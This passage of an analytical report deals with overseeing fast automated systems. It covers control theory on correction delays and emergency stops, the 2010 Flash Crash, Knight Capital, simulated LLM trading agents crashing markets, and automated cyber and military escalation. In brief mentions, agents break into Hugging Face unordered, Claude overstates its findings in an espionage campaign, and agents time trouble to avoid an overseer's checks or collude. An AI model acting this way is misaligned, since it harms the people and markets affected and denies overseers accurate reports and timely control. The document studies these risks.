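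A strong, late correction can destabilise a system even when its errors would not have grown on their own. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) shows that, in this case, the correction rate k times the delay d must be below π/2, or about 1.57, for the system to be stable. If an overseer acts on hour-old information and removes the reported error at a rate of 160 per cent an hour, k × d is 1.6, and a small harmless error will turn into growing swings.

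An overseer can get around the 1.44 limit by accounting for corrections already under way. The official in the example knew how many shares had already been sold, and could have used this to work out that the price was back to normal. Kunisch and Rodrigues use the same idea. They take the latest estimate of the system, add the effects of corrections already under way, and calculate what the state will be when the next correction arrives. This can stabilise a system despite a delay that would defeat proportional correction, but it requires a good model of how the disturbance grows. It also magnifies errors. With a ten-minute doubling time, projecting 20 minutes ahead multiplies any error in the starting figure by four, and projecting two hours ahead multiplies it by 4,096. People understand the growth of heat in a metal bar well enough to do this, but they understand the behaviour of several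 thousand AI agents much less well.

### Stopping everything at once

An overseer who can switch the agents off does not need to find the right strength of correction. A single stop cannot cause oscillation, and it ends the growth however late it comes. The delay still matters because the disturbance keeps growing until the stop. After a delay d, a disturbance with doubling time T has grown by a factor of 2^(d/T). One that doubles every hour grows by a factor of about 17 million in a day.

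Because the growth is exponential, stopping slightly earlier makes the final size much smaller. Stopping an hour earlier halves it, and stopping after 12 hours instead of 24 divides it by 4,096. If damage becomes irreversible at 1,000 times the starting size, the overseer has about ten doubling times in which to act, roughly seven times longer than proportional correction allows. An emergency stop is therefore better suited to a slow overseer, provided that everyone can accept the damage done before it and the loss of any useful work the agents were doing.

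Growth of this kind usually reaches a limit before it runs its full course. A disturbance that doubled every ten minutes for the bicycle firm's 25 hours would grow by a factor with 46 digits, which is impossible for any real quantity. Before then, the buyers would run out of money or the agents would run out of computers. Reaching a limit may be harmless, as when a spending cap ends a bidding war, but growth may also stop only because every machine in the network is already infected.

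### How much the overseer needs to know

Keeping a single growing disturbance under control takes very little information, even though the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run make oversight look like mainly a problem of volume. Suppose the overseer knows that a price gap lies within a range one dollar wide. One doubling time later, the gap and the uncertainty have both doubled, so the range is two dollars wide. A yes-or-no answer about whether the gap is in the upper half brings the range back to one dollar. One bit per doubling time is therefore just enough to keep the uncertainty from growing, and anything more reduces it.

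This is the simplest case of the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes the general result for linear systems without noise. Each independent way the system can become unstable has a growth factor per time step, called an unstable eigenvalue. The smallest channel capacity that allows stability is the sum of the logarithms of these factors. In base 2, a disturbance that doubles each step adds one bit to the required capacity, one that quadruples adds two, and those that shrink on their own add nothing. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) derives a bound for continuous time and notes that unknown disturbances and communication delays never lower the requirement.

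Correcting a disturbance that doubles every ten minutes therefore takes about six bits of information an hour, roughly the content of one English word. Even 10,000 separate disturbances like this would need only about 17 bits a second, or two or three words, and an ordinary reader takes in four words a second. But an overseer correcting just one such disturbance could receive a thousand times the information needed and still fail at proportional correction if all of it arrived 15 minutes late.

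The theorem assumes that somebody has already worked out which quantity matters and can report it in the most compact form possible. This is easy for a price, but for a large group of agents, most of the work is finding the few relevant bits among billions of irrelevant ones, so the volume of data becomes a burden again. A better dashboard therefore helps only with dangers that its designers thought of.

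Errors in the reports make timing matter even more. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* deals with noisy links, where the relevant measure is "anytime capacity", roughly the rate at which a channel can carry information if the chance of error about each older bit has to keep falling quickly as time passes. The usual measure of capacity is not enough because it allows the receiver to wait for a long message before decoding any of it. A controller cannot wait, because an uncorrected mistake about an unstable system grows exponentially.

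### Where the equations stop applying

All of these results come from linear models, in which a disturbance twice as large grows twice as fast and responds twice as much to correction. Many real systems behave roughly this way near their normal state, and engineers often study them with a linear approximation, as *Variable-delay feedback control of unstable steady states in retarded time-delayed systems* (2010) does. The approximation breaks down further from that state. Similar methods can keep a linear system near a point, keep it within a region, or bring it back from anywhere. For nonlinear systems, these are fundamentally different problems, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* stresses. For example, an official who can hold a share within a few dollars of its normal price may be unable to rescue it after it has lost half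 its value.

The single fixed delay is also a simplification, but probably a harmless one. Overseers usually act on a mixture of fresh and old reports. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that a linear feedback loop with such a mixture of delays is stable whenever it would be stable with a single delay equal to their average. Treating all reports as equally old is therefore the more cautious assumption.

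A constant growth rate is harder to defend. This section uses a doubling time of ten minutes for easy arithmetic, but the true doubling time for trouble among AI agents surely varies with the task, the number of agents and how they are connected. Control can still work when growth is unpredictable. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a time-varying strategy that stabilises such a system over a channel of limited capacity. But an overseer who has to guess the growth rate cannot tell from the table above which corrections are safe, and would have to rely on a short delay or a stop.

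The equations also assume that the overseer's presence does not affect the disturbance. Being watched does not change a price gap, but it may change how AI agents behave, which could help or hurt. If they expect a penalty, even one that comes days later, they may never start the trouble, and then the 1.44 limit is irrelevant. If they know that the manager reads the report at nine, they may wait until just after nine to start.

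## Market crashes that outran human traders

The best-documented runaway interaction between automated systems is the Flash Crash, which occurred in American financial markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. At its lowest point the market was down about 9 per cent. More than half of that drop happened in five minutes, and the market recovered most of its losses within the hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share markets, investigated the crash together. They published their findings that September as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

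### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. To protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Most of the times below come from the joint report, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quotes at length. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, adds figures for how many contracts buyers were offering to buy.

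| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Buyers have orders waiting for about 100,000 contracts |
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell, with fewer than 50,000 buy orders waiting |
| 2:40 | Only 15,000 buy orders remain, and the price begins to plunge |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remain. The price has dropped about 5 per cent in five minutes, or $2,700 a contract. The exchange halts trading |
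| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then climbs |
| 2:51 | The program sells its last contracts |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell all day, often within milliseconds, and try to hold very little at any moment. At first they bought many of the selling program's contracts, as did ordinary investors. Once the high-frequency traders had as many as they wanted, they sold them on, mostly to each other, and the joint report compared the contracts to a hot potato. Other firms bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market.

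This passing around sped up the original sale. The mutual fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however quickly that finished the job. Suppose that B contracts a minute change hands for unrelated reasons, and that each contract the program sells changes hands c times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

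0.09 × (B + c × s).

If the pace settles, it settles at s = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09c). The program sells about 10 per cent of B each minute when c is 1, 16 per cent when c is 5, and 90 per cent when c is 10. If c is above about 11, the pace never settles, and sales increase every minute until something else stops them. The formula is a simplification, since c surely varied from second to second, but it explains how traders who bought almost nothing on balance could still make the program sell faster, because the program treated a busy market as one with plenty of buyers.

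Meanwhile, many trading firms had stopped trading. SEC staff interviewed firms that summer, and Berman recounts that they had stopped because prices were moving too fast and they had hit limits on their positions or losses. They also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Each firm's decision to pause was prudent, but the firms paused at different times, so buyers disappeared while sell orders kept coming. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent at one point, and nobody put up the roughly $25 million that would have stopped the fall there. The shares were down 36 per cent before they rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes. Traders had noticed the crash within minutes, but this did not help much because they did not understand what was happening.

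The worst phase of the crash in futures lasted five minutes, but the investigators' final report came out 147 days after the crash. Their preliminary report, published after 12 days, offered no real explanation. The SEC then needed about three months to assemble the share market's records, and its staff still had to work mostly minute by minute because nobody could reliably put events in order to the millisecond.

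The exchange's computers imposed the five-second halt automatically because the next sales would have moved the price too far at once. The halt was too short for anyone to investigate, but traders and their programs could enter and cancel orders while no trades went through, and buyers came back. The timing suggests that the halt caused the recovery, although one case cannot prove it.

No such halt applied to shares across all exchanges, and many fell furthest after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

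### The dispute over the cause

CME, the company that runs the exchange, rejected the regulators' emphasis on a single seller. In a reply reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it argued that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading and less than 9 per cent of trading while the program ran, and that market sentiment had already turned before the sale began. The point about sentiment is fair, given how many buy orders had gone by 2:32. The point about volume is weaker, because fast traders passing contracts back and forth inflated the totals that CME was dividing by. The program was selling nearly 19 times as many contracts as those traders were ever willing to hold (about 4,000), which is a better measure of the sale's size.

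Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that others doubted the hot-potato account itself. Kirilenko and colleagues list several more views. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sold at whatever price buyers were offering and only waited for buyers to come to it. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the program's own trades and found that it did both about equally. They suspected that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index had broken. A third group found signs that trading had become dangerously one-sided hours before the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year.

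Most of these accounts concern what started the fall, which may have had more than one cause. The speed gap is more relevant to what the fast traders did once the price was falling.

### Fast traders who did nothing unusual

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from over 15,000 accounts. They used the three earlier days to identify traders who bought and sold constantly but held little, and classified the 16 most active of them as high-frequency traders. Then they checked, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with recent prices, and whether the pattern changed during the 808 seconds of the fall.

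The slower traders' pattern changed, but the high-frequency traders' pattern hardly did. The test covered so few seconds that it could have missed a modest shift among the high-frequency traders, though it was sensitive enough to find one among the slower traders.

A fixed rule, such as the fast traders' rule of holding few contracts, can calm a market after a small shock and make a large shock worse. On an ordinary day, if somebody sells 2,000 contracts, the fast traders buy them and resell them a little later when other buyers arrive, so the price barely moves. On 6 May the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or 2,600 a minute. If the fast traders had bought them all, they would have reached their usual maximum of 4,000 in about 90 seconds. After that, the rule would have required them to sell as fast as they bought, so they would have absorbed no more of the selling. Just before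 the halt they also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further as they did.

High-frequency traders were also good at selling just before the price fell. On the three earlier days, they accounted for 34 per cent of the sales that accepted a buyer's current price, but 55 per cent of the last 100 contracts sold this way before the price dropped a step. This costs slower traders very little in normal times, but in a crash it means the fastest traders help use up the last buy orders at each price.

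An overseer watching each program for departures from its normal behaviour would therefore have found almost nothing wrong with the most active ones. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, take this as a warning about AI agents, because each can work as designed while their combined effect is destabilising. The useful warning sign on 6 May was an 85 per cent fall in the total number of buy orders before the price plunged. But the orders close to the current price, which traders could see, had stayed steady for most of the day. Investigators found the decline only when they examined the full list of orders afterwards.

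The evidence above concerns the futures market. In the share market, Berman reports that high-frequency traders went from roughly neutral to net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45 and traded much less afterward. The investigation supported neither the claim that they directly caused the crash nor the claim that they stabilized prices.

### One firm's error

The Flash Crash resulted from trading by many firms, but Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 came from a fault in its own software. Knight was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

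Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The program contained disused code that had once counted the shares already bought and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but not the eighth. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on the old code, so customers' orders on the eighth server activated the old code, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second.

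Knight's staff had trouble at every stage of responding. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the error, but they were a type staff did not normally read. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position growing in one account. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The monitoring screen also lagged and did not show the account's limit. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the program while it was still trading, and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers as well.

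By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, a combined average of about $2.5 million a second. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. At that average rate, a program that enforced the limit would have stopped trading within a second.

Forty-five minutes is a respectable time for finding an unfamiliar software fault, so the people at Knight were not especially slow. Their mistake was to look for the fault before stopping the trades, which they could have done without a diagnosis.

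### Shorter events

Kirilenko and colleagues remark that the Flash Crash looked like an isolated event until 15 October 2014, when something similar happened in US government bonds. Between 9:33 and 9:45 that morning, the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and came back, with no news to explain it. An official who needed 15 minutes to respond would have been too late to intervene. Five American authorities published a joint report in 2015 and found no single cause. Fast trading firms did more than half of the trading and stayed in the market, though with smaller orders, while the banks that traditionally deal in these bonds pulled back further.

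In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011 that each lasted less than a second and a half. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and by more than 0.8 per cent in total. These events were much more common at durations too short for people to respond. Johnson and colleagues attributed this to a switch from a market of humans and machines to one in which machines trade only with machines.

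Later work casts doubt on that explanation. Braun and colleagues found in 2018 that a single order produced the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the events of this kind they examined. One big order that uses up all the nearby offers can move a price ten steps without any program responding to another. Golub, Keane and Poon had earlier blamed a type of order that lets a trader sweep through the offers on one exchange even when better prices are available deeper in another exchange's list. These events show that prices often move faster than people can react, but most are poor evidence of trading programs triggering one another.

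### Simulated crashes with language models

None of these programs could read the news and reason about it. To find out what happens when traders can, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first tested how three language models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and saw recent prices, its own profit or loss and, in half the cases, an unsourced report that the company was under investigation over its accounts. With the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, nearly always the entire holding. Without the report, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes sold but often bought.

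Real hoaxes produced similar results. All three models sold everything when shown the fake press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Luna almost always held its shares when shown the false report that hackers posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, usually noting that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28 per cent of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama and in 96 per cent when "the President" replaced his name. It had probably learned about the original hoax and could not judge a slightly altered version.

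Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents with these measured habits into a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent made one decision every 240 seconds, the time a popular open-source trading agent took to make one. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. A fall of at least 5 per cent within the simulated hour counted as a crash.

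Without agents, the false headline lowered the price by only 0.1 per cent. The market crashed in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92 per cent with 200. With 400 agents, it crashed in every run, whichever model the agents used.

The price fell further when 400 agents sold than when one large seller did, mostly because the agents sold faster. Other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price has dropped, and the price stops falling when they buy as fast as the sellers sell. A large seller with 120,000 shares to sell over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which gives a drop of $2.50, close to the 2.6 per cent fall in the simulation. The 400 agents together own the same number of shares, but almost all of them see the headline and sell within four minutes, at about 467 shares a second, which gives a drop of $5.83. The simulated price fell by more, 9.6 per cent on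 average, probably because agents sold in blocks of 300 at uneven moments and each sale moved the price more once it was already volatile.

Some agents also worsened crashes they had not started. In one test, an outside seller pushed the price down 9.2 per cent, roughly as far as the market fell in 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, which sold because the price was falling, the drop reached 17.3 per cent. Gemini agents increased it only to 10.8 per cent, and Luna agents made no difference.

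| 400 DeepSeek agents with | Average fall after the false headline | Average fall in the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| The US single-stock pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| An automatic freeze on the agents' orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Automatic limits on holdings and losses | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| The freeze and the limits together | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| *No agents, for comparison* | 0.1% | 9.2% |

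American exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares if the price stays 5 per cent away from its average over the previous five minutes for 15 seconds. This pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell with the price and the gap never stayed wide enough. Wang and Saxena got much better results from two safeguards that act directly on the agents without waiting for a language model. The freeze blocks agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, and the loss limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent. The limits must not sell the agent's shares. When they did, the price ended down by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each forced sale pushed other agents over their own limits.

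These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that all the agents decide at the same interval. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of runs, although 600 still did so in 97 per cent. With twice as many buyers, 200 agents never caused a crash and 400 always did. The finding that one headline can lead a big enough group of agents to crash the market is therefore fairly robust, but the number of agents needed varies with the assumptions. The finding that the fall deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent is less general, because it comes from one model's tendency to sell when prices are falling.

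The simulated buyers never run out of money or get scared, as buyers did in 2010, so a real crash could be worse. A real crash could also be milder, because the simulation has nobody to check the story and deny it, and no high-speed traders looking for bargains. Most runs used the models' measured behavior instead of live decisions, but 15 runs in which Luna responded to the headline live gave the same results.

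These agents decide every four minutes, which is slow by market standards. An attentive owner could have read the headline, doubted it and stopped any one agent in time. The problem is that hundreds of agents act within the same few minutes while their owners are doing something else. When the DeepSeek agents decided every two minutes instead of every four, the 2010-sized crash deepened to 24.6 per cent, and at one minute it reached 35.9 per cent, because the agents sold again before buyers had absorbed the previous wave of selling.

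By September 2026, the online broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts run by agents. In a simulated market five times deeper, 1,500 agents, equal to about 1 per cent of those accounts, were enough to crash the price every time. For that many Robinhood agents to have the same effect, they would all have to hold the same share and follow the same model, and it is unclear how often that happens.

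### Warnings from central banks

The Bank of England has issued the most warnings about AI destabilizing markets. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, suggested that AI models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said that trading agents could amplify price swings if they all reacted the same way, and that they might need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Within days, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was looking at ways to shut such agents off.

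Two more warnings followed in November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that committee member Jonathan Hall expected more volatile prices and possible collusion among agents. The committee's assessment that month, described in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), considered agents at different institutions that respond to similar information. The Bank's concerns about AI go beyond trading agents. Its half-yearly assessment in July focused on overpriced shares, company debt and cyber attacks, according to The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026).

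These are forecasts by people whose job is to anticipate risks, and no market crash has yet been shown to be caused by AI agents of this kind. Some experiments do support Hall's worry about collusion. Aldridge and Krawciw describe simulations in which self-taught trading agents earned collusive profits without exchanging messages. In related simulations, such agents inflated price bubbles together in some markets and failed to coordinate in others, which kept prices there steadier.

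Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada make a similar two-sided argument about financial crises in general. When a shock hits, each bank has to choose between holding on and selling before the others do, and the right choice depends mostly on what the others choose. AI can make that judgement much faster than a committee of bankers. If the AI systems expect the shock to be minor, they buy what others are selling, and the market may settle sooner than it would have under human control. If they expect a crisis, they race each other to sell, and a collapse that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that central banks will need emergency lending that starts automatically, because officials could not meet quickly enough to arrange it.

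Their argument implies that speed widens the range of outcomes. It may make small crises rarer but large ones harder to stop. If so, a long quiet period in markets full of AI agents would be weak evidence of safety.

### How far markets resemble other fields

These lessons are hard to apply to AI agents mainly because markets are unusually easy to stop and study. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so a single computer could halt it in 2010, and the CFTC had the relevant records within weeks. American shares trade on many exchanges, and their prices that same afternoon were stranger and the events took months to reconstruct. AI agents that deal with each other across the internet are more like the share market, and many of their interactions leave no common record.

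A market also summarizes the actions of thousands of participants in one number, the price, which a circuit breaker can act on. No comparable number shows whether a group of agents is working towards the wrong goal. Even with a price to monitor, the simulated single-stock pause failed to start because its designers had expected prices to fall in a different pattern. Automatic halts in other fields would have to rely on cruder measures, such as how much money the agents spend or how many messages they send.

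Finally, exchanges can cancel trades. They cancelled those made at the most absurd prices on 6 May, so those sales could still be reversed several hours later. But exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and the firm had to bear most of the loss. Other kinds of harm, such as a stolen file or a wrecked machine, cannot be reversed this way.

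## Escalation between automated cyber and military systems

Unlike traders on a stock exchange, two rival states have no authority above them that can halt both sides at once or cancel what they have done. If their automated systems start reacting to each other, one side has to stop first, and it may fear the consequences. A conflict escalates when it becomes more severe, for instance by moving from spying to sabotage or from sabotage to missiles. Automated systems could escalate a conflict faster than governments can follow, but a fast escalation may also die down quickly.

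### The escalation loop

Suppose two rival states, A and B, both use AI agents in cyber operations. A's defensive agent finds one of B's agents copying documents from a power company in A, which is ordinary spying. Every step that follows can go wrong even if both governments want to avoid a fight.

| Step | How it can go wrong | Where people would normally pause |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: A's agent notices the intruder | It takes spying for sabotage, because the two look alike at first | An analyst checks what the intruder has touched |
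| Attribution: A's agent works out who sent it | A third state or a criminal gang has imitated B | Intelligence agencies compare evidence |
| Response: A's agent disables computers in B | The computers also serve a hospital or a missile-warning system | Lawyers and commanders review the target |
| Reading: B's agent notices the damage | It finds no provocation, because nobody told it about the spying | Diplomats ask A what it meant |
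| Answer: B's agent retaliates, and A's agent detects it | It means to be proportionate but overestimates the damage | Ministers consider letting the matter drop |

People may need weeks to establish who was behind an intrusion, while an agent could guess in seconds, and a third party could exploit that guess. An essay in War on the Rocks lists "catalytic" escalation, in which an outsider sets two rivals against each other, among the dangers of faster decisions with less human involvement. It is also possible that nobody ordered the intrusion, as was the case when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

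Whether the loop escalates depends on g, the ratio of each response's severity to that of the act that provoked it. After n responses, the severity is gⁿ times that of the original act. If both sides try to respond in proportion but overestimate the damage by 20 per cent, g is 1.2 and the twentieth response is about 38 times as severe as the original act. If both sides limit each response to 80 per cent of the severity of the act that provoked it, g is 0.8 and the twentieth response has about 1 per cent of the original severity.

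Twenty responses take about nine months if governments deliberate for two weeks over each, and ten minutes if agents respond every 30 seconds. But speed alone cannot make a shrinking exchange escalate. If g is 0.8, each response is weaker than the last, and faster agents only end the exchange sooner. Automation is therefore most dangerous if it also raises g, or if g is already above 1 and only human intervention would have lowered it.

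Nobody can measure g in advance, because rivals do not test their cyber agents against each other. Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI point out that even in civilian settings, no framework requires AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents.

### The fear of being attacked first

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Thomas Schelling used this example to explain how two nuclear powers could end up in a war that neither wanted. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether a small chance of attack can grow through a "multiplier" as each side adds the other's fear to its own, and whether this can happen even when both sides calculate rationally.

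A simple version of the multiplier works as follows. Each side sees a 5 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. Every percentage point of fear on one side adds r points to the fear on the other, because frightened states are more likely to attack. The fear p on each side, in percentage points, is then

p = 5 + r × p, so p = 5 / (1 − r).

The fear doubles to 10 per cent if r is 0.5, reaches 25 per cent if r is 0.8, and grows towards certainty as r approaches 1.

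Whether a fear of 25 per cent is enough to start a war depends on the advantage of going first. Let F be the loss a state expects if it strikes first, and L its loss if the enemy does. Striking costs F for certain. Waiting costs L with probability p and otherwise nothing. Striking first therefore looks better when

p × L > F, or equivalently p > F/L.

If L is 100 and F is 60, a state will strike first only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If faster weapons can disable most of the enemy's forces before they react, and F falls to 20 as a result, the state will strike even if it is only 25 per cent sure.

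Having less time to decide also makes false alarms harder to correct. Suppose an alarm raises the estimated chance of attack to 30 per cent. A second, independent sensor shows nothing in 95 per cent of false alarms and misses 5 per cent of real attacks. If it shows nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, and even the state with the low threshold should wait. If that state has no time to check the second sensor, it strikes. Each side also knows the other is short of time and may make this mistake, which increases r.

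In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a false alarm. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, asks whether an AI system would have been flexible and wise enough to do the same. A system with a fixed threshold could have done so only if someone had foreseen that particular reason for doubt.

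Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) proposed removing the advantage of going first by building nuclear forces that can survive an attack and so do not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. If B's missiles survive, A will suffer retaliation even after striking first, so F is nearly as large as L and A should strike only if it is almost certain that B will attack. Missiles on submarines can survive a first strike, but many cyber weapons cannot be preserved this way because a single software update can close off access to an enemy's network. A state that expects war therefore has a reason to use that access while it still works.

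AI might also help forces survive a first strike. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's argument that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception. An attacker that cannot be sure of finding the other side's missiles has little reason to strike first, however fast its weapons are.

### The "flash war" argument

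Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, draws a parallel between the Flash Crash and armed conflict. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he warned of a "flash war", in which military systems interact so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation. In an earlier article, reproduced by his think tank CNAS (2018), he noted that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that stock markets have.

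Militaries may not want to give up control, but they fear being slower than their rivals. Rodriguez quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. The pressure to automate is strongest in cyber defence. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, argued in 2020 that a defender facing an automated cyber attack has to let machines respond because humans would take too long to decide.

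The comparison with markets has an important weakness. The trading programs of 2010 already had permission to trade, while a flash war could start only if both sides had authorised their machines to use force. Ships and aircraft also take hours to move into position. The argument is therefore strongest for systems already in place that can act at once, such as cyber agents and missile defences.

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz separates speed from the loss of human control. A country that expects to lose quickly in a war fought at machine speed has a reason to attack first, or to hand more decisions to its own machines. Its rivals cannot see how much the software is allowed to decide, so they may assume the worst. James Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), expects AI to be destabilising even as an adviser, because it would displace human empathy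 and intuition.

However, giving up control can strengthen deterrence, as Hammond and colleagues argued about automatic retaliation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites later experiments in which Schwartz and Horowitz found that backing a nuclear threat with an automated system may make the threat more credible. Such a threat may prevent a deliberate attack but make a false alarm more dangerous.

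Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, explored these ideas in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future conflict between the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other, with large numbers of autonomous systems on both sides. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a move-by-move account.

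After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyber attack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, with little effect. Japan and the United States then held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China watched without intervening. China then followed its AI's advice to blockade a single Japanese port with one destroyer. The American side did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed. China next used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, sinking an unmanned cargo ship. When the allies sent unmanned aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot the aircraft down.

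Nobody had died up to this point. Then the allies sank a crewed submarine, and China fired missiles at the allied fleet, causing casualties. The allies withdrew. At the end of the game, the American side was considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

China let machines make many decisions but still had people in the line of fire, while the allies left more decisions to people and put machines in the line of fire. RAND judged China's arrangement more likely to lead to escalation, because machines can make a mistake before anyone intervenes and the enemy's response then kills people. But the allies' arrangement let China choose when to escalate.

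RAND reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. Misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much, since a one-ship blockade would have puzzled the Americans at any speed. Both sides may have thought it safe to destroy unmanned craft, which would have made further escalation easier. Because people played the game, it is better evidence of how people expect machines to behave and how people react to machines than of what real systems would do.

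### Speed in real operations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that tried to spy on about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, including whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in and what information to take.

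Some security specialists were sceptical of this account, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The 80-90% figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and it measures how much of the work was done regardless of how much each part mattered. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes overstated its findings, so the operators had to check its results. A similar error at the attribution step of the escalation loop could lead a state to retaliate against the wrong country.

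Even if Anthropic's figure is right, people still made the decisions most relevant to escalation. An operation that is 90 per cent automated can still stop whenever its operators hesitate. The campaign is good evidence that AI can speed up the work between human decisions, but it does not show that a state let an agent decide whether to attack.

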